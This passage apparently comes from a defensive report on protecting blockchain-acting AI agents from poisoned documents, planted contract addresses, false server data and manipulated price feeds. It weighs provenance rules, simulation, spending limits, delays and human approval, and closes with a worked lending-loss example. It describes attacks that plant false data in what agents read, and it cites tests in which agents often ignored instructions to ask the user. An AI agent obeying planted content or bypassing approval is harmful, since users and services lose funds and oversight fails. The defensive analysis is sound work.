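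The detector needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an API can't use it unless the provider runs it. RAGSentinel avoids this by examining a separate model. RevPRAG flags an answer without correcting it. Tan and colleagues didn't test it on outdated documents, which may not produce the same pattern as planted ones because they are genuine texts.

### Provenance and current state

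A system can reject some planted documents before adding them to its database. It should record who wrote each document, who can edit it, and where any copied content came from. Software can then apply a fixed rule, such as accepting payment addresses only from pages that named staff control. A similar rule could have kept strangers' instructions in Context7 separate from a library's own documentation.

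The software should enforce the rule itself, because models don't reliably use provenance. When Metales and colleagues gave phi4 a table showing that three reports had the same original source, it still accepted 88% of the false claims, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1%. Provenance checks also can't detect when a genuine page is out of date. Amazon's wiki page would presumably have passed, since it came from the company's own staff.

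An agent can read a setting stored on a blockchain directly from the contract, as in the supply-cap example. But it needs the contract's address, which often comes from a document. An attacker could plant a page that gives the address of a contract they wrote to return false values. The operator should therefore store approved addresses where the agent can't change them.

The agent also usually reads the blockchain through a company's server, which can return false data, like the server that returned made-up share prices in the TradeTrap tests. Comparing data from two servers run by different companies would help. The value might also change between the reading and the transaction, so the contract should check it again when the transaction runs.

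### Controls that work when the agent is wrong

Some controls can limit the damage even if the agent treats false information as true. Algithami sorts connections between agents and blockchains partly by how much authority the agent has. Some agents only read data, some prepare and simulate transactions, and others sign transactions themselves. If an agent only prepares transactions, another program or a person can still reject them.

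Transaction simulation runs a proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state and lists what would change. If a user asked to swap 1,000 USDC for ETH and the simulation shows the ETH going to a stranger, the software can block the transaction. To make this comparison, the software needs a record of what the user wanted that the agent can't rewrite. Algithami proposes a standard format for these statements of intent and another for recording why a system allowed or blocked each transaction.

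As with AgentDAO, simulation can confirm a transaction that rests on a false premise, such as a $600,000 loan against 100 ETH valued at $8,000 each. The actual result can also differ from the simulated one if someone moves the market or replaces a contract's code before the transaction runs.

Spending limits don't require anyone to detect the error. A limit of $1,000 per payment would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's accidental transfer. The limit should cover a period as well as each payment, or an attacker can repeat a small theft. It should also count units of the token leaving the account, because a dollar limit depends on a price that could be wrong. FARSIGHT's halts and position limits also worked without relying on the model to determine whether the news was true.

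A delay gives false prices time to return to normal and people time to notice a mistake. It helps only if someone is watching and can cancel the transaction. Delays can also hold up repairs, such as Moonwell's correction of the cbETH price. A better design would delay large payments but let a trusted group reduce limits immediately.

Software outside the model has to enforce human approval too, because agents in the CrAIBench tests often ignored instructions to ask the user. The person also needs information that didn't come from the agent. If the approval screen shows only the agent's valuation, the person has to rely on the same false price. People also start approving requests without reading them when there are too many.

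### A lending agent with three checks

Suppose an agent arranges loans in USDC, and a borrower offers 100 ETH as collateral. The market price is $2,000 per ETH and the service lends up to 75% of the collateral's value, so the correct maximum loan is $150,000.

The agent makes two mistakes. It follows an expired guide that recommends taking the price from a single exchange pool. It finds a rejected proposal to raise the lending limit to 90% and treats it as current. Meanwhile, an attacker has pushed the pool's price to $8,000. The agent calculates a loan of

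100 × $8,000 × 0.90 = $720,000

and the service loses $520,000 if the borrower abandons the collateral.

If the agent checks the proposal against the contract, it restores the 75% limit, but the loan is still $600,000. If it also checks the guide's validity interval, it finds the current manual, which requires the median of three recent prices. If the other two feeds report $1,995 and $2,005, the median is $2,005 and the loan falls to $150,375. That is $375 above the correct maximum but still well below the value of the collateral.

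Suppose one of the other feeds takes its price from the same pool. Two feeds report $8,000, so the median is $8,000 and the agent again approves $600,000. The service still stands to lose $400,000, even though the document and proposal checks both worked.

Limiting total lending to $100,000 a day would reduce the loss. At the false price, the attacker needs only about 16.7 ETH as collateral to borrow $100,000. That ETH is really worth about $33,000, so the service would lose about $67,000 a day until somebody noticed. A limit for each borrower would help much less, because the attacker could open more accounts.

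| Control | What it catches here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Validity interval of the guide | The expired advice to use one pool | A wrong manual with no recorded end date |
| Lending limit read from the contract | The rejected 90% proposal | A harmful limit that members approved |
| Median of three prices | One manipulated feed | Two feeds that share the same pool |
| Transaction simulation | A payment to the wrong address | A loan based on a false price |
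| Daily lending limit | Losses above the limit | Smaller losses repeated each day |
| One-hour delay and a second price check | A price that has returned to normal | An attacker who can afford to hold the price up |
| Human approval | An ETH price that is obviously wrong | A plausible price for an unfamiliar token |

Some of these controls can't be used for the riskiest collateral. A token that trades in only one pool has no second market price, and the person approving the loan may never have heard of it. The service could set a very low limit for such a token, but refusing it as collateral would be safer.
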